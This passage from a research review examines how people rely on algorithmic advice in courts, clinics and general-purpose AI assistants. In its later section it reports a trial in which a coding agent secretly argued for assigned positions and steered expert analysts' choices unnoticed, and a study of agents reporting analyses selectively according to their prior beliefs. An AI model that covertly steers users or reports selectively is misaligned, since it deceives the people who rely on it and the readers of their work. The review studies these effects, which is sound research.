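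A court could not easily pick out the better judges in advance. Experience, party, sex, race and a law degree did not predict performance. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but the estimate is imprecise. A judge's past results are the most useful guide, but hardly any court collects them. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule on overrides will suit every judge, since a rule that restrains most judges, whose overrides do not help, also stops the few whose overrides do.

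### Whether judges have other aims

Judges may care about things the algorithm ignores. A judge who releases a single mother despite a high risk score may have predicted the risk correctly and accepted it. Calling the release an error assumes that the judge's only aim is to prevent misconduct.

The assumption is reasonable for bail in this city, since the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might legitimately differ over which misconduct matters most, so Angelova and colleagues also counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only violent arrests, and then weighted each offence by its cost to society. On the last measure, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial gaps, so the weaker judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness. Some judges could still be pursuing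 an aim that the law forbids, such as going easy on people with jobs, in which case the finding would show that they depart from their legal task rather than that they predict badly.

The objection is much stronger for sentencing, where punishment and deterrence are lawful aims, as the Loomis case illustrates. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to sentencing. New York bail falls in between, because the law directs judges to consider whether defendants will return to court but also requires them to weigh many other factors.

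People who agree on the aims can still disagree about how much weight each deserves. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated how bad an unnecessary cash bail would have to be, relative to a mistaken release, for the Wisconsin judge to be clearly preferable to the tool. It had to be at least 1.6 times as bad when the risk was a missed court date, but only about a third as bad when the risk was a violent crime. Below those values, the data did not show which was better.

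### Who bears the overrides

Judges override the advice more often for some racial groups than for others. New York's tool recommended release for nearly the same share of Black, Hispanic and white defendants (87%, 88% and 85%). In violent felony cases, judges followed that recommendation for 26% of Black, 32% of Hispanic and 43% of white defendants. They set bail or ordered detention for 44% of the Black defendants recommended for release, compared with 29% of the white ones.

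The gap in release between Black and white defendants falls from 17 points to 9 when Goh and colleagues account for factors such as the charge, criminal record and housing. But the part of the gap these factors explain isn't necessarily fair. The tool already takes criminal record and housing into account, so a judge who holds an old conviction against someone again is counting it twice, and this hurts Black defendants more. The remaining 9 points could reflect bias, or something the data don't contain, such as what the prosecutor asked for.

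Research on Kentucky that Pruss summarises found that judges rejected lenient recommendations for Black defendants more often than for similar white defendants, so racial disparities grew after the state adopted its tool. The same research found no overall increase in releases, although Albright found many more decisions without money bail. The two studies measure different things, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that a change in decisions gets people out of jail. In Virginia, where a tool identifies low-risk offenders who could avoid prison, Black defendants got longer sentences than others with the same score.

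Other overrides in Virginia are easier to defend. Young people get high risk scores because youth predicts reoffending, so following the advice would have meant longer sentences for them. Many judges were more lenient, and a judge can reasonably treat youth as a reason for mercy as well as a sign of risk. Pruss also cites a Pennsylvania study in which staff screening reports of child neglect used their discretion to reduce the racial disparity in a tool's recommendations. Among the RAND judges, though, racial gaps in detention were smaller where judges followed the advice more, and on the current evidence that is the more common pattern in bail cases.

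### What would settle the question

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance among judges. They report that the tool's influence in Virginia shrank over the years, whereas automation bias should have made it grow. But nearly all of this evidence comes from American judges, who have more independence than prison staff such as the Catalan validators. As with VioGén, asking validators to rate some prisoners before they see the program's rating would show how much it influences them. The Catalan justice department could also publish how often people with high ratings get leave or parole, which is the decision that matters to the prisoner.

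The most useful missing record is whether judges opened the assessment at all. Without it, New York can't tell whether judges distrust the assessments or aren't receiving them, and Pruss's interviews suggest that delivery is worth checking first. Asking judges who depart from the advice to record whether they disagree with the forecast or have another reason would help to distinguish judges' mistakes from deliberate leniency. Some would write whatever sounds best, but even rough answers would be better than inferring motives from outcomes.

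Neither record would show how a detained person would have behaved. More trials like Dane County's would help, with more judges and better tools, and the Harvard lab that ran it has others under way. A bolder trial would make the tool's release recommendations binding in a random half of cases. The tool could then order people released but could not jail anyone. Courts could begin with misdemeanours, where New York's judges already follow 83% of release recommendations, and compare missed court dates and new arrests between cases where the advice was binding and cases where judges could overrule it.

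## Health care: whether clinicians notice wrong advice

Medical researchers can take a scan or recording for which they know the correct answer, attach wrong advice to it, and count how many clinicians accept that advice. Studies of judges have to estimate which advice was wrong, because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved on release. Several teams have run the medical experiments since 2023, and clinicians accepted a lot of wrong advice, though in working clinics they also ignore a lot of correct advice.

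### Mammograms with false ratings

In the clearest early experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was an AI system, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

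| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study. All three groups did about equally well when the advice was right, so the difference in skill showed only when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow ratings that were too high, which could send healthy women for more tests.

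The fall in accuracy from 80% with right advice to 20% with wrong advice overstates the harm of wrong advice, because it also includes the benefit of right advice. If an inexperienced radiologist working alone would have got 55% right, for example, right advice would add 25 points and wrong advice would take away 35. We can't separate the two effects because nobody rated the images without advice.

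*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that the radiologists' ratings had no consequences for patients. The high error rate exaggerates the total damage, but it probably makes each error easier to catch, since a radiologist who has just seen two bad suggestions has reason to look harder at the next. A rare error after months of good advice may get past more people.

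Sánchez also describes a small eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases without AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time.

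In this study, the software's wrong advice consisted of leaving cancers unmarked. A radiologist can look at a marked spot and disagree, but finding an unmarked cancer means searching the whole image as carefully as if the software were not there. That takes away much of the reason for having it.

### Bad at catching errors, better at finding cancer

The effect on patients depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. If it misses one in ten, and readers lose 32 points of sensitivity on those, the overall loss is 3.2 points. A gain of 3.6 points on the other nine would cancel that loss.

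The gains in practice seem larger than that. Sánchez summarises MASAI, a Swedish screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual method, and their reading workload fell by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which would suggest missed cases, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, and some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm.

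Radiologists can therefore be poor at catching the AI's mistakes and still do better with it than without it. This supports the researchers who worry more about people rejecting good advice than following bad advice, at least for tasks where the software is accurate and points to a specific place in an image. It is less reassuring about the cases where accurate software makes a mistake.

### A heart-sound AI that got worse

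Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether clinicians notice when a system they have reason to trust stops working. Their 48 participants were 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 heart recordings and classified them as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

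The AI gave the right answer for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, when the AI was always wrong. There were only two possible answers, so they were right only when they rejected its advice. They accepted it about 42% of the time. Anyone who had realised the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by giving the opposite answer every time.

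Half of the participants classified each recording on their own before they saw the AI's answer. Their unaided accuracy held steady, so the recordings were not getting harder for them. Participants with the AI did worse than the AI alone in the first block and worse than the unaided doctors and students in the other three, so the combination never did better than whichever was stronger at the time.

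In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the advice ended up with 52% accuracy, against 65% for those who saw it at the start, even though answering first should reduce anchoring. Those who answered first gave up correct answers after seeing the advice.

After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

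A rough calculation shows why the AI's drop in accuracy was hard to notice. Suppose a participant is right 75% of the time alone, and is equally likely to be right whether or not the AI is. They would disagree with the AI on about three of the first ten recordings, four or five of the second ten and five of the third. Participants were not told the right answers as they went, so they saw only a small rise in disagreements, and any disagreement could have been their own mistake. Someone who has heard that the AI is 96% accurate will reasonably blame themselves. Participants' confidence in their own answers did fall sooner than their trust in the AI, although their unaided accuracy had not changed.

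This excuse doesn't apply to the last ten recordings, where the same person would disagree seven or eight times, though by then they may have learned to doubt their own hearing.

Over a third of the participants were students, none of the participants saw a patient, and the reliability always fell in the same order. A real fault might be subtler, or come and go, which would make it harder to spot. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share the job of detecting faults, because they can see patterns across many patients. Their result is good evidence for Green's argument that agencies should have to show human oversight works before they rely on it.

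The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, shows what can happen without such monitoring. Hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. Sánchez reports that a later check on 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse who dismissed most of these alerts was making good decisions. But no nurse could have worked out the miss rate, because the program gives no alert for a case it misses.

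Doctors may also get worse at checking the software as they use it. Schlicker's participants kept their unaided accuracy during a single session, but Sánchez describes a Polish study that followed 19 endoscopists for longer. When working without AI, they found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. Differences in the patients or the season may have contributed to the drop, so it is only an early warning sign.

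### Clinicians who saw the results

Feedback should help clinicians notice wrong advice, because it shows them whether the advice was right. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine doctors 21 short written cases. Each case came with an AI recommendation, and 11 of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. After every decision, participants found out whether the advice had been right and won or lost ten points.

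They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones, which is clearly better than officer A, who followed good and bad advice equally often. They made the right choice in about 66% of cases, whereas accepting everything would have given 48% and rejecting everything 52%. Still, they accepted half of the wrong advice despite repeated feedback that the system was wrong more than half the time. They had rated the wrong recommendations as less trustworthy, so some of them probably accepted advice they doubted.

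The participants came from a paid online panel that did not check their professional licences, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. The result is better evidence about nurses than about doctors.

The researchers told Choudhury's participants whether the advice was correct. In real medicine, doctors only find out what happened to the patient, which depends partly on what the doctors did. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, showed that this difference matters. They asked 105 doctors to treat 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the drug worked equally well in both groups.

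| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors treated | 89% | 56% |
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without it | 20% | 20% |
| Expected recoveries among 30 patients | about 19 | about 14 |
| Doctors' rating of how well the drug worked (correct answer: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |

Doctors gave the drug more often to patients the AI had labelled as sensitive. More of those patients therefore recovered, which seemed to confirm the label. To detect the error, doctors would have had to compare only the treated patients in each group, or treat both groups equally often. In a second experiment, where the drug had no effect, the doctors again followed the labels and failed to realise that it didn't work.

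The doctors knew nothing about the patients except the label, so it was reasonable to follow it at first. But following it produced evidence in its favour. Experience with a tool is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy when people act on its advice.

### Wrong advice from a chatbot

A chatbot can explain a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) described a trial to measure how this affects doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

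The 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who got the original recommendations, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the loss averaged about 28 points per case. NEJM Clinician, a medical news service, reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT.

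Like the mammogram study, this trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group that worked without AI advice. Sánchez points out that it also had no group without training. Wrong advice clearly still misled doctors after 20 hours of training, but the training may have reduced the effect.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) supplies the missing comparison. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the rest, the assistant ran unseen in the background, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested.

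When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. About 70% of the matches that count as overreliance under the broad definition would therefore have happened anyway, because the doctors tended to make the same mistakes as the software on these cases. Seeing the advice may explain the 17-percentage-point difference, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

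Overall, doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The doctors working without it weren't allowed to look anything up, so the benefit in ordinary practice would probably be smaller. At least one of the researchers works for or has ties to the company that makes the assistant.

These findings don't prove that doctors defer to machines in particular. Sánchez cites an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. Accuracy fell by a similar amount in both groups. Doctors who respond this way rely too much on the advice, but they don't show automation bias.

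Telling doctors to be suspicious of AI won't help much if the difficulty is judging any confident advice about a hard case. But AI does make the problem bigger, because software that is wrong about a disease can mislead every doctor who uses it, while a colleague with the same mistaken idea misleads only the few who ask.

### Right advice that doctors ignore

Experiments with planted errors can make doctors look more deferential than they are, because they count only following bad advice as a mistake. When most of the advice is good, ignoring it becomes a larger problem than following the occasional wrong recommendation.

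In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, as well as their usual reference sources. Sánchez reports median scores of 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little from a tool that scored so much higher than they did. They may have asked it the wrong questions, or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression. Today's models are far stronger, so doctors lose more by ignoring them.

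The best evidence on what happens in working clinics comes from Penda Health, a chain in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training followed by an internship. An early version of its tool, AI Consult, gave feedback on a visit when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback.

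Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how Penda then rebuilt the tool. A language model now reads the record as the clinician fills it in and returns a green, yellow or red result. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a small bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red shows a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on, but they can still leave the decision unchanged.

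Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians in early 2025. For the other half, the software ran without displaying anything, which made it possible to count the warnings those clinicians would have received.

At first, clinicians who saw the warnings were hardly more likely to fix the problem than those who didn't. In both groups, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with at least one red warning unresolved. Penda's managers reviewed the warnings and found them generally sound. They then coached clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as champions, and told each clinician their own rate of unresolved warnings and how it ranked against their peers'. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other group.

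Independent doctors reviewed the records without knowing who had used the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. In the first month, before the campaign, that group had only about 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could have been due to chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

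The campaign worked, but some of the clinicians who left a warning unresolved were probably right. Reviewers found a meaningful diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the last result for diagnosis was red, compared with 21% where it was green. The warnings were informative, but reviewers found no such error in more than half of the red cases.

### The Kenyan trial

In a second study at Penda, from April to July 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They published the study in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Clinicians could ignore the advice, and the trial added no incentives to follow it.

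An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and the clinicians' responses. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4%.

| Response to a red warning | Cases out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Followed it partly | 573 |
| Did not follow it | 232 |

The panel judged the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Even if those included all 195 decisions to follow the advice fully, the panel must also have rejected at least 521 of the 805 decisions to depart from it, or 65%. The people whom such tools are supposed to help most were therefore often relying on them too little.

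However, the panel worked from written records. A clinician may have known, without writing it down, that a patient couldn't pay for a test or had already tried the recommended drug. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this information $U$, and a panel can easily mistake a decision based on it for carelessness. Such information is unlikely to explain most of the 521 cases, but it could explain some.

Clinicians with the tool kept better records, and their odds of writing down an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan were each about 70% higher. But patients did not measurably benefit. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other.

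The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower. This reversal may be partly because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the tool may not have helped.

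One reason may be that most people who visit a clinic with a cough or a fever get better whatever the clinician does. Agweyu and colleagues say a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare outcomes such as deaths and hospital stays. Another reason may be that clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the most urgent advice, which would limit the benefit the trial could show. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the senior researcher Bilal Mateen called the results "reassuring but also sobering".

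The trial gives little evidence on whether clinicians notice wrong advice, because only 4% of its advice was wrong, compared with 30% in the mammogram experiment and 50% in the Pakistani trial. It shows how clinicians behave on an ordinary day, whereas the laboratory studies show how they behave in the unusual case where the advice is bad. The same clinician can fail in both situations.

### Matching the advice without being moved by it

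A trial in Chinese hospitals gives a real example of officer B, who agrees with the tool almost all the time but would have decided the same way without it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which included 111 specialists and 2,069 patients. A chatbot interviewed some of the patients before their appointments and wrote a report for the specialist, with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests.

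The specialists' notes agreed with the chatbot's diagnosis in about 67% of the cases the researchers examined and disagreed in no more than 6%. In the rest, the specialist had written nothing to compare. The agreement rate among comparable cases was therefore above 90%, which is close to the Spanish police figure.

Yet the researchers detected no difference between the notes of specialists who had seen a chatbot report and the notes of those who had not. A computer program used to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance. The specialists who saw a report spent about 15 seconds on it, and their consultations were 29% shorter, probably because the chatbot had already taken the patient's history.

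Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that the specialists didn't just copy the chatbot. It probably is, but their test detects consistent differences across many notes. If the report improved one patient's diagnosis and worsened another's, the two changes could cancel out, as happened in Dane County's courts.

### When the employer counts departures

The clinicians described so far could all reject advice without being punished. Plaintiffs in the lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that the American insurer UnitedHealth uses, allege that employees would be punished for rejecting its advice.

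nH Predict estimates how much care an elderly patient will need after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which patients and the families of patients who have died filed in a federal court in Minnesota, says that it compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million other patients. It then predicts a length of stay and a discharge date. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, under which private companies provide the government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth's employees review each case, and the company decides when to stop paying, so on paper the program only advises.

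The plaintiffs allege that in practice nH Predict makes the decision. They say the company set a target of keeping nursing home stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, and disciplined and fired employees who deviated from it, whether or not the patient needed more care. They cite an investigation by the health news site STAT for both claims. They also allege that employees refused to show patients and their doctors the program's reports, saying the reports were proprietary.

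A 1% target would leave very little room for judgment. For a patient with a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applies to an employee's average, 50 such patients have 1,000 projected days in total, and the employee can add ten. Two patients who each need five more days would use all ten, and a third could stay longer only if another patient left earlier than projected.

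UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It describes the program as a guide to the care a patient may need and says coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In February 2025 the court let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed and dismissed the others, mainly because federal Medicare law overrides them. At that stage a court considers only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim, so the ruling does not establish that the target existed or that anyone lost a job over it.

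The best-known number in the case, the program's alleged 90% error rate, is also the weakest. The plaintiffs base it on their claim that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, a figure from a study of a different kind of insurance plan. If both numbers are right, 100,000 denials lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals. Losing that often on appeal is a serious matter for the company, but we can infer little from it about the other 99,800 denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

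Even so, the reversals are hard to explain if employees reviewed the cases carefully. An employee who had looked closely at those 180 cases, and was free to reject the projection, should have caught many of the mistakes before patients had to appeal. The patient's own doctor, who has examined the patient, is best placed to notice a mistake, but can't override the projection and allegedly can't see it either.

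Penda also counted how often its clinicians departed from the software's advice and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. That campaign reduced errors, so measuring departures can be reasonable. But Penda's managers first checked that the advice was good, and independent doctors then reviewed the resulting care. Penda praised clinicians who used the tool well, while the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth fired people. An insurer also saves money when a patient's care ends early, so it has a reason to count extra days of care rather than mistakes.

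The company's records could show whether employees were free to disagree with the projected dates. If they were, some stays should end before the projected date and others after it, with longer stays for patients whose doctors reported complications. Otherwise, payments should stop on or very near that date regardless of what the doctors wrote. Records from before and after the alleged target took effect would be even more useful, because they would show whether the same employees stopped granting extra days once their employer began counting them.

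## General-purpose assistants: whether people's decisions remain their own

VioGén, RisCanvi and nH Predict each answer one kind of question. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude answers almost anything, from how to fill in a tax form to whether to forgive a brother. The person who asks usually deals with the answer alone, with no prosecutor or second doctor to see the advice and nobody to appeal to if it is bad.

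Many questions people ask general-purpose assistants have no answer that anyone can check. Researchers can check whether a mammogram shows cancer, but not whether someone should have stayed in a dull job. Without a checkable answer, they can measure how often people change their minds after getting advice, but not whether people rely on it too much.

A chatbot also gives reasons for its advice, and will supply more if the user objects, whereas VioGén gives a risk level. Reasons should help, because a person can judge an argument even when they can't judge a bare score. But a language model can argue well for either side of most questions, so a well-argued answer is weaker evidence than it looks.

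### An agent with a hidden preference

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran on questions of this kind. The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Each spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to determine whether an advisory programme had made the farms in a fictional cooperative more productive, then recommended either rolling the programme out or ending it.

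The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told it to make the best honest case for that option, without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. The German news site KIberblick reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) that no participant guessed that anyone had set the agent's preferences. The rates for each choice come from a Ukrainian news report, Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

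| Choice | The two options | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | By production, or equally | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Adjusted levels, or changes over time | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | All members, or only those enrolled | 81% |

On average, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The 86% includes choices they would have made anyway. To exclude these, the researchers compared how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it with how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points. If nobody picked an option just to be contrary, the coin flip determined about 72 of every 100 choices, and in the other 28 the analyst would have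 chosen the same option whatever the agent argued.

In 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had no view yet. When the analyst had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time if the agent argued against it, compared with 6% if the agent agreed. Since the agent usually spoke first, the 60% is probably based on a couple of dozen choices. By comparison, in the pooled experiments of Berger and colleagues, people adopted the AI's answer in only 34% of disagreements where it was right.

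The researchers had also assigned the agent a side on the final recommendation, but it had less direct influence there. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 54% of analysts recommended a roll-out when the agent favoured one, and 36% when it didn't. With 50 people, this difference could be due to chance. The researchers' main analysis gave a p-value of 0.069, just over the usual threshold, even though the test was one-tailed, which makes it easier to pass, according to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*.

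By that stage the analysts had a numerical result and a threshold of 3% to 4% improvement, but the earlier choices had shaped the result. Suppose the programme raised yield per hectare by 5% but also raised costs, so that yield per dollar rose by only 2%. An analyst who had chosen to measure yield per hectare would recommend a roll-out, while one who had chosen yield per dollar would recommend ending the programme, and both would be applying the threshold honestly. The four assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, so its result is less certain than the 86% figure.

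Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. The 15% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone justifying a statistical method will normally talk about the method and wouldn't mention a colleague who had suggested it either. Stronger evidence is that the agent influenced the analysts who thought of the recommendation as their own about as much as those who credited the agent.

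The trial has clear limits. Its agent was instructed to take a side, so an ordinary agent may push analysts less. The trial used one task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

### Persuasion or lost autonomy

One view of the trial is that nothing went wrong. TecnoAndroid's article points out that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not in itself mean giving up intellectual autonomy. The agent did not lie, both options were defensible, and an analyst who knows nothing about farms has no particular reason to resist a good argument about how to measure a harvest. The agent was also useful. Three of the 50 analysts who used it made serious methodological errors, compared with six of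 another 11 who chose to work without AI. Those 11 were less experienced, so the comparison proves little, but someone who has seen an agent get the code right may reasonably listen to it on other matters.

However, the agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option, and in 39% of the choices the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. If the coin had landed the other way, most analysts would have defended the opposite choice. They would probably have been just as confident, since those who followed the agent every time were as sure of their recommendation as everyone else. The analysts had reasons for their choices but hadn't weighed them against the reasons for the alternative.

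The trial didn't test whether participants would have stood by their choices after hearing the opposing case, and Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether they were persuaded or just went along.

If the analysts had flipped the coins themselves, the results would have been much the same, and nobody would say they had lost their autonomy. But they would have known that the choices were arbitrary, and a careful analyst would have told the cooperative what happened under the other options. So the clearest loss falls on the report's readers, who take the signature as a sign of independent judgment. Turner (2026) similarly argues in *AI advice and expert judgment* that an analysis can have correct code and calculations and still depend on judgment calls its author barely considered.

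These effects can occur without AI. The first figure named in a meeting can anchor everyone else's estimates, and people may not notice. A writer in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, consults AI about emails and outlines. The writer admits to checking for its influence only by asking "Does it feel like AI is influencing me?", and compares this to asking a friend who has had four beers whether they are fit to drive. We can't tell whether the agent was unusually persuasive without a comparison group of analysts who worked with an opinionated human colleague.

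A popular model advises thousands of teams, whereas a colleague influences only one. With no assigned preferences, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams used such an agent and followed it 86% of the time on each choice, about 55% of them (0.86⁴) would make the same four analytical choices, against 6% if each team chose at random. An agent without assigned preferences probably makes a weaker case for its choices, so the real figure should be lower than 55%. Still, a government that commissioned three evaluations could mistake one model's default choices for agreement between three groups of experts.

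An outside reviewer may not notice bias in an AI's analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave AI agents opposing prior beliefs and had them analyse the same data on questions from political science, public health, psychology and biology. The agents reported different and often opposite conclusions, and many of their reports passed a methodological review. Each analysis was defensible by itself, but the agents were biased in which analyses they tried and which of those they reported.

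### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to an AI changes people's willingness to decline questions they lack the knowledge to answer. In five experiments, 3,132 participants could answer or decline each of six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Some could also consult an AI or, in the last experiment, saw its answer automatically.

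The researchers chose the questions so that the AI would fail. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, and the small model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered incorrectly. In experiments 2 to 4, some participants also gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI |
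|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and people with it got 9.2%. Some people with AI must therefore have given a wrong answer when they knew the right one or could have worked it out. Average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

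Financial incentives made people more careful. They consulted the AI less often and got more answers right, but still declined to answer far less often than people who had no AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected the AI to weaken the incentives' effect on declining, but the AI and the incentives acted more or less independently.

With these stakes, answering pays only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. In the second experiment, participants with both AI and money at stake reported average confidence of 73.5, which made answering seem worthwhile, but they were right only 17% of the time. On those averages, they would have lost about 38 cents over six questions, compared with eight cents for people without AI. Declining every question would have cost nothing. They seem to have responded sensibly to the incentives but greatly overestimated how much they knew.

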